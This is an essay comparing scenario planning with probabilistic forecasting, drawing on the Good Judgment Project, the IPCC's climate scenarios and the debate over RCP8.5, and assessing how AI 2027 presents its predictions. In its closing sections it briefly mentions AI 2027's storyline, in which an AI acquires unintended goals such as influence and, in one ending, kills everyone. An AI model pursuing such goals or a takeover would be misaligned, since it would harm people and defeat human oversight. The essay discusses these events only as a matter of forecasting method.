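In the first year of the intelligence tournament, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training, and to different ways of working with other people (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each training course took about 45 minutes.

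Scenario training taught people to think up new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also taught them not to predict too much change or let the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught people to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

The table gives average Brier scores on the tournament's scale of 0 to 2 for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Each figure is a simple average of the scores for people working alone, people who could see others' forecasts, and teams.

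| Training | Forecasts in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Over the whole year, forecasters with scenario training did slightly better than those with no training, and those with probability training did slightly better still. The statistical tests suggest that scenario training improved scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual forecasters differed), and that probability training improved them by about a seventh of a standard deviation more. Scenario training seems to have helped mainly in a question's first week. Stories may help people think of possibilities before the news has ruled many of them out, but the pattern could also be due to chance.

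The ranking of the two courses is uncertain. Members of the team later reanalysed the first year using only the 384 forecasters who had attempted more than 30 questions, and found no difference between the courses. Probability training improved Brier scores by 10% and scenario training by 11%. A difference as small as the one Mellers and colleagues found could easily go undetected in a group of that size. The cut-off may also have changed the comparison, because people with either kind of training attempted fewer questions than untrained people.

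Scenarios made Tetlock's experts worse at forecasting in his earlier experiments, but they made the tournament's volunteers better. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the volunteers had learned to check their totals, were forecasting over months as news came in, and could see their scores. We can't tell how much the warning to check totals helped, because no group learned to write scenarios without it.

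The project later merged the two courses and asked trained forecasters which of the principles they were using. Kokotajlo notes that only one principle, comparing the question with similar cases, was associated with significantly better forecasts. He suspects this may be partly because questions with good comparisons are easier. Still, comparison is a natural way to check a story. Someone who has just read a gripping account of a coup can ask how many countries in a similar position had coups in the past twenty years. This is harder for an AI that automates its own research, because people disagree about what counts as similar.

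### Readers of a long scenario

The forecasters in Istanbul read a single sentence and immediately gave a number. Tetlock's experts worked through many scenarios. Someone who reads all of *AI 2027* does neither, so it isn't clear that either result applies to that reader.

There is reason to expect a similar effect from *AI 2027*, which links its events by cause and motive, as the Istanbul question did, and supplies far more of both. It also unpacks only one side of the question, since it offers no equally detailed account of progress stalling. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. A plan with seven steps, each 90% likely to succeed if the earlier ones do, has a 48% chance of working. Failure is slightly more likely, but a story about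 it would have to place it at one of seven steps, each of which is unlikely to fail. Similarly, AI progress might slow because of a chip shortage, a lack of training data, a new law or a financial crash, but a story about any one of these would seem less natural than a story in which progress continues.

Readers of a single story also miss the warning that Kokotajlo got from his list. If they conclude that events like those in *AI 2027* have a 60% chance of happening, nothing prompts them to add up the probabilities they would give the alternatives.

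Experiments on scenario planning give some support to the idea that a detailed story makes a future seem more likely than it is. Freight experts' views tended to move towards whichever scenario the researchers had randomly given them, and psychology students who read scenarios became more confident in their forecasts. But the freight experts also spent a morning discussing their scenarios, which may have contributed to the shift.

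But a long scenario can contain real evidence, so a rise in a reader's estimate isn't always a bias. Detail can also make a story less believable. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made far fewer conjunction errors when the parts of a description clashed, as with a man who is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby. A reader who finds one event in *AI 2027* absurd may reject the rest, and so underestimate the probability of the broad claim that AI will speed up AI research.

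A fair test would separate the story from the evidence in it. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the full narrative, a plain list of the same forecasts and supporting evidence, or nothing. Everyone would then estimate the probabilities of some of the story's specific events and of a complete set of competing outcomes, including slow progress. If people who read the narrative gave its events higher probabilities than people who read the list, the difference would be due to the storytelling. Researchers would have to wait for the actual outcomes to learn whether the storytelling had made people less accurate.

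## Should scenarios be given probabilities?

Scenario writers can state how likely each scenario is or leave readers to judge. Wack's team at Shell left it to readers, and many scenario planners still do. Climate scientists have argued about this choice since 2001, so we can now see how readers use scenarios that come without probabilities.

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for the world's greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The researchers who wrote them gave no probabilities and said that none of the scenarios was a central case or a best guess. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Nakicenovic, who had led the work on the scenarios, replied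 with Grübler in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grübler and Nakicenovic, 2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one.

### Reasons to leave probabilities out

People who oppose giving scenarios probabilities worry that readers will pay attention only to the most probable one. Suppose a port authority has four flooding scenarios, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Its engineers may design a new sea wall for the 50% scenario and forget about the 5% one. But if being unprepared would cost £100 million in the 50% scenario and £10 billion in the 5% one, the expected losses are £50 million and £500 million. Used properly, the probabilities are then a reason to spend more effort on the unlikely scenario. However, opponents are probably right that readers often won't multiply each probability by the loss.

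Another objection is that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes the view that climate change involves "deep uncertainty", meaning that researchers don't know, or can't agree on, which models to use, what values to put into them and how the parts interact. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which contained the 40 scenarios, says that researchers always leave out some things because they don't know about them. It calls this uncertainty "non-quantifiable and irreducible" in principle.

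These are good reasons to distrust a figure like 12%, but a researcher could give a range instead. Given a range of 5% to 30%, the port authority would know that it shouldn't expect the scenario or ignore it. If the experts' estimates ran from 1% to 90%, though, Grübler and Nakicenovic would be right that guessing adds very little. We can't tell from past forecasts which of these cases we are in. Tetlock's nuclear specialists beat a simple rule over 25 years, but the emissions scenarios of 2000 covered a period four times as long.

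An emissions scenario specifies the world's emissions for every year of the century, and the chance that real emissions will match it exactly is practically zero. Many different stories can also lead to similar emissions. It makes more sense to ask for the probability of a range, such as the chance that emissions in 2100 will be higher than they are today.

Finally, emissions depend on decisions by people who may have read the scenarios. If the IPCC announced that deep cuts had a 10% chance, some governments might decide that cuts were hopeless and not attempt them. The low estimate would then be partly self-fulfilling. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because their forecasts don't affect the weather.

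This problem is more serious for some users than for others. A government deciding whether to tax coal gains nothing from an estimate of the chance that it will do so. But a port authority has almost no influence over the world's emissions, so it can treat other people's decisions as outside events to be forecast. Most of the questions in Tetlock's tournaments were about human choices, and some people answered them well. Researchers can also leave the choice of policy to governments by giving *conditional* probabilities, such as the chance of more than 3°C of warming if current policies continue.

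### Reasons to include them

According to the IPCC's summary, Schneider and others replied that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers inevitably will, without the techniques that experts have for controlling well-known biases.

This happened almost immediately. In July 2001, two climate researchers needed probabilities for emissions to calculate probabilities for future warming. They noted that the IPCC hadn't given any, so they treated 35 of its scenarios as equally likely.

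When scenarios are given equal odds, an outcome's probability depends on how many scenarios someone happened to write about it. If three scenarios out of seven involve rapid cuts in emissions, equal odds give rapid cuts a 43% chance. If the writers add two more variations on rapid cuts, the chance rises to 56%, although nothing in the world has changed. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026) describes large collections of climate scenarios as "unstructured" and "serendipitous", and notes that the IPCC, campaign groups and national committees still often rely on statistics from them. It proposes a way to weight the scenarios.

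A further, practical argument for probabilities is that nobody can prepare equally for everything. Axios' *A new science of prediction* gives the example of COVID-19 in 2020. In one scenario, countries controlled the virus fairly quickly and life went back to normal. In another, the pandemic lasted for years and reversed globalisation. Both were plausible, but no president or chief executive could prepare for every such scenario.

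Anyone who divides a limited budget is acting on some view of the odds. Suppose the port authority can spend an extra £20 million on a higher wall, which will save it £400 million in the worst scenario and nothing in the others. The extra height is worth paying for if the worst scenario has more than a 5% chance (20/400). An authority that builds the higher wall is betting that the chance is above 5%, even if it says it has no opinion on the probability. This partly answers the objection about deep uncertainty, since the authority only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 5% and doesn't need a precise number.

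### How a worst case became "business as usual"

The best-known example of readers supplying their own odds is RCP8.5, a climate scenario published in 2011 in which the world burns enormous amounts of coal. The 8.5 is the extra heating of the Earth in 2100, in watts per square metre. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that under this scenario the Earth would be about 4.9°C warmer in 2100 than in the late nineteenth century.

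The developers of RCP8.5 intended it as a high-emissions scenario, but according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), both scientists and popular writers widely described it as "business as usual". A reader would naturally take this to mean what will happen if we carry on as we are. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. The label persisted even in Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, which reported on their criticism but said that RCP8.5 was meant to show a "business as usual" world.

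Other climate scientists disagreed with Hausfather and Peters or thought the point was minor. Michael Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, took Hausfather to be arguing that business as usual would probably lead to only 3°C of warming, rather than the 3 to 5°C people usually cited. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought the change was "just not very substantive".

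Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy had argued that RCP8.5 closely matched the total carbon dioxide emitted so far. Hausfather and Peters answered that, by the same method, two scenarios with lower emissions matched the near-term totals much better. In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy called RCP8.5 "neither problematic nor misleading". Both sides were checking a scenario against data, as one would check a forecast. But even a perfect match would have been little evidence about 2100, because the scenarios all start from roughly the same place and diverge later.

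In April 2026 the researchers who design scenarios for the next IPCC assessment dropped this level of emissions as implausible. President Trump then posted that the IPCC had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* that the IPCC had made no such admission. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) defended the scenario's history in *On the death of RCP8.5*, writing that researchers had designed it to explore a worst case and that it wasn't the most likely outcome even for a world that did nothing about climate change.

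They are right that a worst case isn't refuted when it fails to happen. But people who spent years calling the scenario business as usual can't fairly use this defence, because they had in effect predicted it. Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often read the scenario this way.

Hausfather has tried to estimate how much the misreading mattered. Current policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming by 2100 than SSP5-8.5, the direct successor of RCP8.5. He thinks that about 0.7°C of this difference probably comes from real progress in reducing emissions, and that the other 1°C exists because the high scenario was never particularly likely. If he is right, more than half of the apparent improvement comes from treating an unlikely scenario as the expected one.

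In this episode, leaving out probabilities didn't stop readers from fixing on one story, and they chose the most extreme. A stated probability might not have helped. If the developers had written "less than 10%" next to RCP8.5 in 2011, some readers would have ignored it, just as American officials in the 1930s ignored the warning attached to their population projection. But critics could at least have pointed to the number.

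### The 2026 climate scenarios

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) presents the new set of seven scenarios. The warming figures below are Hausfather's, from a simple climate model, and the full climate models may give somewhat different results.

| Scenario | What happens to emissions | Warming in 2100 (90% range) |
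|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with governments abandoning climate policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then a steep fall | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Current policies stay frozen at 2025 levels | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-low | Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Cuts that will probably keep warming below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
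| Low-to-negative | Later cuts, then large removals of carbon dioxide | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | Warming stays as close to 1.5°C as plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

Van Vuuren and colleagues again give no probabilities for the scenarios. They say that High is not business as usual and that nobody should consider Medium the "most likely" scenario. They think other researchers' recent work on emissions probabilities can be valuable, but they leave likelihood to later research because estimating it requires subjective judgements that the research community doesn't widely share.

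They do require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a "non-negligible likelihood" of occurring. They set no numerical threshold, but count a scenario as implausible if its likelihood is too low to matter for the purposes of the exercise. They also expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. So they make rough judgements of probability without putting numbers on them. They think the old high scenario has a negligible chance, the new one has a small but relevant chance, and the middle of the range is more likely than the edges.

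By contrast, climate scientists readily give probabilities for the warming under a particular scenario. The 90% range for the High scenario is 1.8°C wide, slightly more than the gap between the central estimates for High and Very low. The World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the modelling, warns in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 in the High scenario. Scientists can check their climate models against a century of temperature records, but they have no comparable way to check a model of what governments will decide in 2070.

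This arrangement suits governments that want to compare policies. It's less useful to the port authority, which needs the overall chance of 3°C of warming and therefore has to weight the scenarios. I expect many such users to choose Medium, because of its name and because it follows current policies. Shell's managers similarly took the middle of their three scenarios as the best guess.

### Breaking scenarios into questions

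In 2020 J. Peter Scoblic, an expert on prediction, and Philip Tetlock proposed a compromise. They thought scenarios were too broad for a government to act on and forecasts were too narrow. Good forecasters can estimate the chance of a deadly naval clash by December, but officials want to know how threatening China will be in twenty years. Nobody can score an answer to that question. Scoblic and Tetlock also wrote that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing on questions three to five years ahead.

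They therefore suggested that planners write scenarios for the distant future and then look for short-range questions whose answers would show which one is approaching. Their example was a set of four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, called "Triumphant", "Ascendant", "Stagnant" and "Imploding". A cluster of questions for Triumphant China might include these:

- Will China control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea held by Taiwan, on 31 December 2020?
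- Will China's economy grow by more than 10% in 2023?
- When will China's global television network have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America?

Forecasters give a probability for each question and update it as news comes in. If most of the forecasts in the cluster start to move towards Triumphant China, officials can take that scenario more seriously before any of the events has happened.

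American intelligence agencies have used a similar idea since the early 1960s, when they listed actions, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might come before a Soviet attack. Such lists have a weakness, because people who have imagined a scenario tend to see signs of it everywhere. A question that passes the clairvoyance test reduces this risk, because somebody has decided beforehand how many troops count as "large". Including questions whose answers could count against the scenario also helps.

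### A signpost in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much one signpost should change the probabilities we give to scenarios. Suppose the port authority uses three scenarios, for high, medium and low total emissions up to 2100, defined so that exactly one must happen. Its signpost is whether the world burns more coal in 2030 than in 2025. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Emissions to 2100 | Chance now | Chance of more coal in 2030 if this future is coming | Chance after "yes" | Chance after "no" |
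|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 80% | 40% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 60% | 35% | 52.5% | 65% |
| Low | 20% | 15% | 7.5% | 28.3% |

The overall chance of "yes" is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 40%. If coal use does rise, the chance of high emissions becomes

(0.2 × 0.8) / 0.4 = 40%.

One answer has doubled the chance of high emissions, but medium emissions are still more likely.

The authority can revise the chance of high emissions before 2030. If forecasters next year raise their estimate for the coal question from 40% to 70%, that chance rises to 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 6.7% = 30%. This works as long as the news that changed the forecasters' minds has no other bearing on long-term emissions.

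A planner who refuses to give the scenarios probabilities can still use part of this calculation. Whatever the starting odds of high emissions relative to medium emissions, a "yes" multiplies them by 80/35, or about 2.3. The planner can therefore report which scenario the evidence favors, and how strongly, without saying how likely either one is. But this still requires the 80% and the 35%, and a critic who thinks nobody can know such probabilities will object to those too.

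A signpost can be dramatic and still barely change a scenario's probability. China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023, well short of the 10% in Scoblic and Tetlock's question. Suppose the Triumphant China scenario had started with a 25% chance, and that growth above 10% had a 4% chance in that scenario and a 1% chance in the others. The actual growth figure would have lowered the scenario's probability to 24.4%. Growth above 10% would have raised it to 57%, but almost nobody expected that.

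It's also easy to count the same evidence twice. If the port authority adds a question about how many new coal power stations open by 2030, the answer will probably match the one on coal use. Multiplying the odds by 2.3 a second time would make high emissions look more likely than medium ones (about 1.7 to 1), even though the second answer adds hardly any evidence. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend a varied cluster of questions partly for this reason.

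### Choosing the questions

A planner can think of hundreds of possible signposts, and good forecasters have limited time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, uses *conditional trees* to choose among them. Forecasters start from a long-range question, then estimate how their answer would change if some earlier event did or didn't happen. Each outcome is a branch, where they can look for the next useful question. For example, the best question for 2035 may be about carbon capture if coal use rises by 2030, or about oil if it falls.

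The point is to rank questions by how much their answers would change the long-range forecast. Here is an invented example, where the forecast is a 30% chance of more than 3°C of warming by 2100:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" | Average change | Expected improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will coal use be higher in 2030 than in 2025? | 40% | 45% | 20% | 12 points | 0.015 |
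| Will every large economy repeal its climate laws by 2030? | 1% | 80% | 29.5% | 1 point | 0.0025 |
| Will the next climate summit finish on time? | 50% | 31% | 29% | 1 point | 0.0001 |

The average change for the coal question is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12 percentage points. The last column squares the changes before averaging them, which gives how much knowing a question's answer would lower the forecaster's expected Brier score on the long-range question. The coal question is the best of the three by either measure. The repeal of climate laws would matter a great deal, but it's so unlikely that we usually learn nothing by asking about it. The two measures differ on whether the repeal question is more useful than the summit question.

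These figures come from the forecasters' own estimates. If the forecasters are wrong about how coal use affects long-term warming, they will rank the questions wrongly. A high rank means only that they expect to learn a lot from the answer.

### From scenarios to questions and back

RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus have put these ideas together in a method called *integrated strategic forecasting*, which they published in 2026. For the port authority, it would work roughly like this:

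1. Managers, subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results agree on the topic and the period. Here it might be flood risk up to 2100.
2. They write scenarios in the usual way.
3. They break each scenario into drivers, smaller drivers and signals. One driver might be coal use in Asia, a smaller driver the cost of solar power with batteries, and a signal the number of new coal power stations.
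4. They turn the signals into questions that somebody can resolve, and keep the ones with the most valuable answers.
5. They arrange these questions on a map that shows which driver each one belongs to.
6. Forecasters answer the questions and give their reasons. The team uses both to revise the scenarios, especially when an answer contradicts an important assumption.
7. The team briefs the authority in time for its next planning round and then repeats the process.

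Revising the scenarios is important because the real future may not be among them, as Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge about their seven. Updating the scenarios' probabilities with Bayes' rule won't reveal this problem by itself. Suppose world coal use halved by 2030, an event with a 1% chance under each of the port authority's three scenarios. The probabilities of the scenarios would not change, because the event was equally unlikely under all of them. The sensible response would be to ask what everybody had misunderstood about coal and revise the scenarios accordingly.

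The method can also miss events that nobody thought to ask about. Axios gives the example of CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that won its discoverers a Nobel Prize in 2020. When the original paper came out in 2012, journalists didn't recognise its importance and none wrote about it. A planner listing signposts that year would probably have left it out.

### Do the combined methods work?

There doesn't seem to be any direct evidence that combining scenario planning with forecasting improves either forecasts or decisions. Scoblic and Tetlock argued that their method should work, and RAND and Metaculus call theirs exploratory. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* explains how analysts could fit forecasting into scenario planning and other methods they already use. This may make the combination easier to adopt, but it doesn't test whether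 the combination helps. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of research on forecasting and foresight, calls much of the literature "immature".

In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) responded to six commentaries on their proposal to combine scenarios with probabilities. Several of the commentators were sceptical about doing this under deep uncertainty, because they distinguished risk, which people can quantify, from uncertainty, which perhaps they can't. Short-range questions avoid part of this objection, since forecasters have a good record on them. But the link between short-range answers and the distant future is doubtful, and no tournament has tested it.

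The closest thing to evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, where volunteers trained to use scenarios made slightly better forecasts than untrained volunteers. But they answered questions about the next few months, and didn't use the answers to choose between scenarios for the next few decades.

Researchers could compare these methods by randomly assigning planning teams to use scenarios alone, forecasts alone, or scenarios with clusters of questions, and giving each team the same budget to prepare for events up to ten years away. They could then check whose forecasts were most accurate and whose spending was most useful. They would need many teams working on many topics, since with only a few topics one lucky guess could decide the result. They could also check whether the answers to the short-range questions in the first two years pointed towards the scenario that most resembled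 the world in year ten.

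## What does AI 2027 claim to be?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe *AI 2027* as a forecast in some places and as an exploration in others. They call the story their "best guess". They also say that by making concrete predictions, and asking people who disagree to do the same, they "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". Tetlock asks much the same of forecasters. But in the same introduction they admit they have set themselves "an impossible task", and they compare their work to the US military's war games over Taiwan. Later, they say they aren't very attached to this particular scenario and would love readers to write others.

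These statements are compatible, but readers need to know what the team was guessing at before they can say which events would count against the guess.

### The predictions

Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that a scenario forecast differs from fiction because its author is trying to say what will actually happen. Most fiction writers want to entertain or prove a point, he said, so it's dangerous to learn about the world from their plots. He had noticed the difference at a workshop run by AI Impacts, a small think tank, where everybody wrote a short story about the future of AI. Some, including him, wrote dated timelines that started in the present, while others described a day in somebody's life in 2035.

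His timeline seems to have grown into *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *AI 2027* cites it as a reason to take the new scenario seriously. It says the earlier scenario got many things wrong but correctly predicted chain-of-thought (models writing out their reasoning before they answer), inference scaling (using more computing power for each answer), sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Collier (2026) calls the predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

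How good this record looks depends partly on whether a prediction with the wrong date counts as a success. Scott Alexander is also very impressed by the record in *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, but he lists the export controls among the mistakes. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that there would be controls, but he expected them in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022. AI also beat humans at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he expected, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted didn't happen. Readers should judge the dates in *AI 2027* as strictly or as generously as they judge his date for the export controls.

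The record also supports the new scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026 better than its later ones. For those two years, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, which Kokotajlo had already shown he could do well. From 2027 onwards, the scenario depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, and we can't judge from the earlier scenario's success how well he can predict that.

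### The exploration

The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that when they got to the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped to play war games and used the results for inspiration. In one game the players had their AI systems invent a reliable lie detector. This made it much easier for two countries to agree on a treaty, because they could question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was planning to break it. But the president also used the machine to test people's loyalty. Many failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed.

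Kahn wanted scenarios to produce discoveries like this one, which is worth thinking about even if nobody ever builds such a machine. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio seems to value *AI 2027* for similar reasons. He recommends it as a "scenario-type prediction", but he praises it because it can help people notice important questions.

The team also had to fill the story with details that they had little reason to believe. In *AI 2027*, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election, but Kokotajlo says they weren't confident that Vance would run. They asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and picked their best guess. By late 2027 the AI systems in the story are more capable than the best humans in most fields, and the team compares predicting their strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They described a strategy anyway because they thought the project would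 lose much of its value if they wrote only that the AI would find some way to win.

In *50*, an August 2026 episode of his podcast AXRP, Filan asked Eli Lifland why a forecast needed two endings. Lifland said the team wanted to show what success would look like. They also learned from writing that ending, because they tried for a while to write a slowdown long enough to solve the safety problems properly but couldn't make the international politics believable. And they worried that readers who saw only one ending would think the team was more confident than it was.

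The AI 2027 team first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control if the story forked in October 2027, so it isn't a forecast in the same sense. They also don't recommend the slowdown as a plan, and say they disagree with many of the choices people make in both endings.

### What the best guess covered

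Filan also asked whether readers should think of the story as plausible, most likely or the median outcome. Lifland said the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, but had never worked out in much detail "the exact thing we were optimizing for".

AI 2027 doesn't describe only the most likely event at every step, because that would have made the story too calm, like Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something crazy happens, which this method would leave out every month. He thinks the scenario should probably have included more surprises, although each one would have given critics another improbable event to object to.

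On the big questions, such as whether the AI ends up with goals its developers didn't intend, the team tried to depict what they thought most likely. But "best guess" meant different things in different parts of the story:

| What happens in the story | What kind of guess it was |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI arrives in 2027 | The most likely single year, with medians somewhat later |
| Within a year, AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything | Roughly the team's median, but they thought it could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower |
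| AI comes to want things like knowledge and influence for their own sake | The likeliest of several hypotheses, to which Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% |
| OpenBrain keeps racing and the AI kills everyone | What seemed most plausible to the team |
| OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control | The likeliest route to that outcome from the same starting point |
| Vance becomes president | A pick that Kokotajlo says readers shouldn't take too seriously |

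The range in the second row runs from about ten weeks (five times faster than a year) to five years (five times slower). Even someone sure that the acceleration would start in early 2027 shouldn't have been sure it would finish by the end of the year.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains how the team came to use 2027. When they started the first draft in January 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means roughly AI that can match top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. The team kept the old date because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely year and, as Alexander admits, because "it would be annoying to change". Lifland told Filan that moving the events by a year or two would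 have been a lot of work. The team therefore originally chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median, but by publication it was only his mode, the single most likely year.

In February 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that there was about a 50% chance of AGI within three years, or by early 2027. A year later his median was 2028, which implies he put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 below 50%. Neither statement gives a probability for 2027 alone, so we can't tell from them how much more likely he thought AGI was in 2027 than in 2028.

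His co-authors expected to wait longer. Lifland's median at publication was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked whether the team really expected things to move so fast and answered "Sort of no". He suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean about a one in five chance of progress at least that fast. That figure roughly describes a group whose members disagreed, and Kokotajlo probably put the chance higher. It also applies only to the speed of events, not to the plot. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the probability of literally this scenario was "extremely small", though he expected what really happens to resemble it in many broad ways.

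### Old modes and new medians

Many readers missed this, which isn't surprising, since the year was in the title and the medians were in a footnote. In November 2025 the team added a paragraph to the introduction of *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive.

The paragraph didn't prevent the confusion. When the team published a new forecasting model that predicted later dates, news outlets reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his predicted date for the end of humanity. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking when humanity would end.

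The team replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying*. They said the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post had compared the old mode with the new model's output at median settings, and the Post had also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. Some newspapers had implied that the team used to be confident about 2027. Several had also presented a date from the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site used Lifland's settings by default.

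It's easy to see how much the choice of starting point matters:

| | Earlier date | Median in January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, starting from the mode | 2027 | December 2030 | 3 to 4 years |
| Kokotajlo, starting from his median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2 to 3 years |
| Lifland, starting from his median | 2031 | January 2035 | 3 to 4 years |

The mistaken comparison overstates the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast by a year. But the newspapers were right that he now expected AGI later, and Lifland's median had moved by about as much as the comparison suggested Kokotajlo's had. AI Futures Project calls the comparison "wrong, but tricky", and admits that the team hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Journalists would have had to search for the numbers needed to compare like with like.

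### Scenarios that make no such claim

Other AI scenarios avoid this problem by not offering a best guess. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five futures for policymakers. AI progress stalls in the first, and a few companies come to dominate in the second. The other three are called Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each of the five has more than one ending. The stalled future, for instance, leads either to cheap, useful AI that most people are happy with or to a wave of cyberattacks using AI systems that anyone can download.

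They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, whose account of the method reads like a descendant of Shell's:

1. They listed 25 factors that could affect important decisions about AI and narrowed them down to nine. One was whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster, and another was whether America's lead over China was less than a year.
2. They treated each factor as a yes-or-no question. Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers.
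3. They discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.
4. They revised these with the help of some 20 experts until they had the final five.

They borrowed ideas from Shell's 2025 energy scenarios, the IPCC's scenarios and *What 2026 Looks Like*, and consulted experts including Kokotajlo and Lifland. They considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided not to because they wanted policymakers to appreciate each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it.

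This let them leave out any future in which powerful, freely available models cause no large-scale harm. They did so "not because it is unlikely" but because cases of misuse mattered more to policymakers. The *AI 2027* team was aiming for predictive accuracy, so it couldn't leave out a likely future for that reason.

The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios do include some numbers. In Take-off, the most dramatic of them, AI systems score 1.21 by the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. This was also the median prediction on Metaculus, so on that measure, at least, the scenario started from what forecasters expected. The Centre says its figures are only illustrations, so a wrong figure wouldn't refute anything, but readers can still use them to see which scenario the world is closest to.

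In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a normative scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The plan would fail if the governments followed it and it didn't work, but not if superintelligence arrived in 2032 because they did nothing. The scenario still includes a forecast, since the team says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments.

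The team described *AI 2027* as a prediction but said that *AI 2040* is not one. Because they drew this distinction themselves, it is hard for anyone to defend *AI 2027* later as having been only an aid to thinking.

### Speculation and false rigour

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, points out in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the team's own description begins "We wrote a scenario". He accepts that the future could conceivably go this way but thinks it is vastly more likely not to. He complains that the team describes no other scenarios and doesn't estimate how likely they are, which he says makes the result speculation. He also suspects that the scenario's vividness misleads people, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. He says that parts of it remind him of a thriller, in a passage quoted in *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast #54*.

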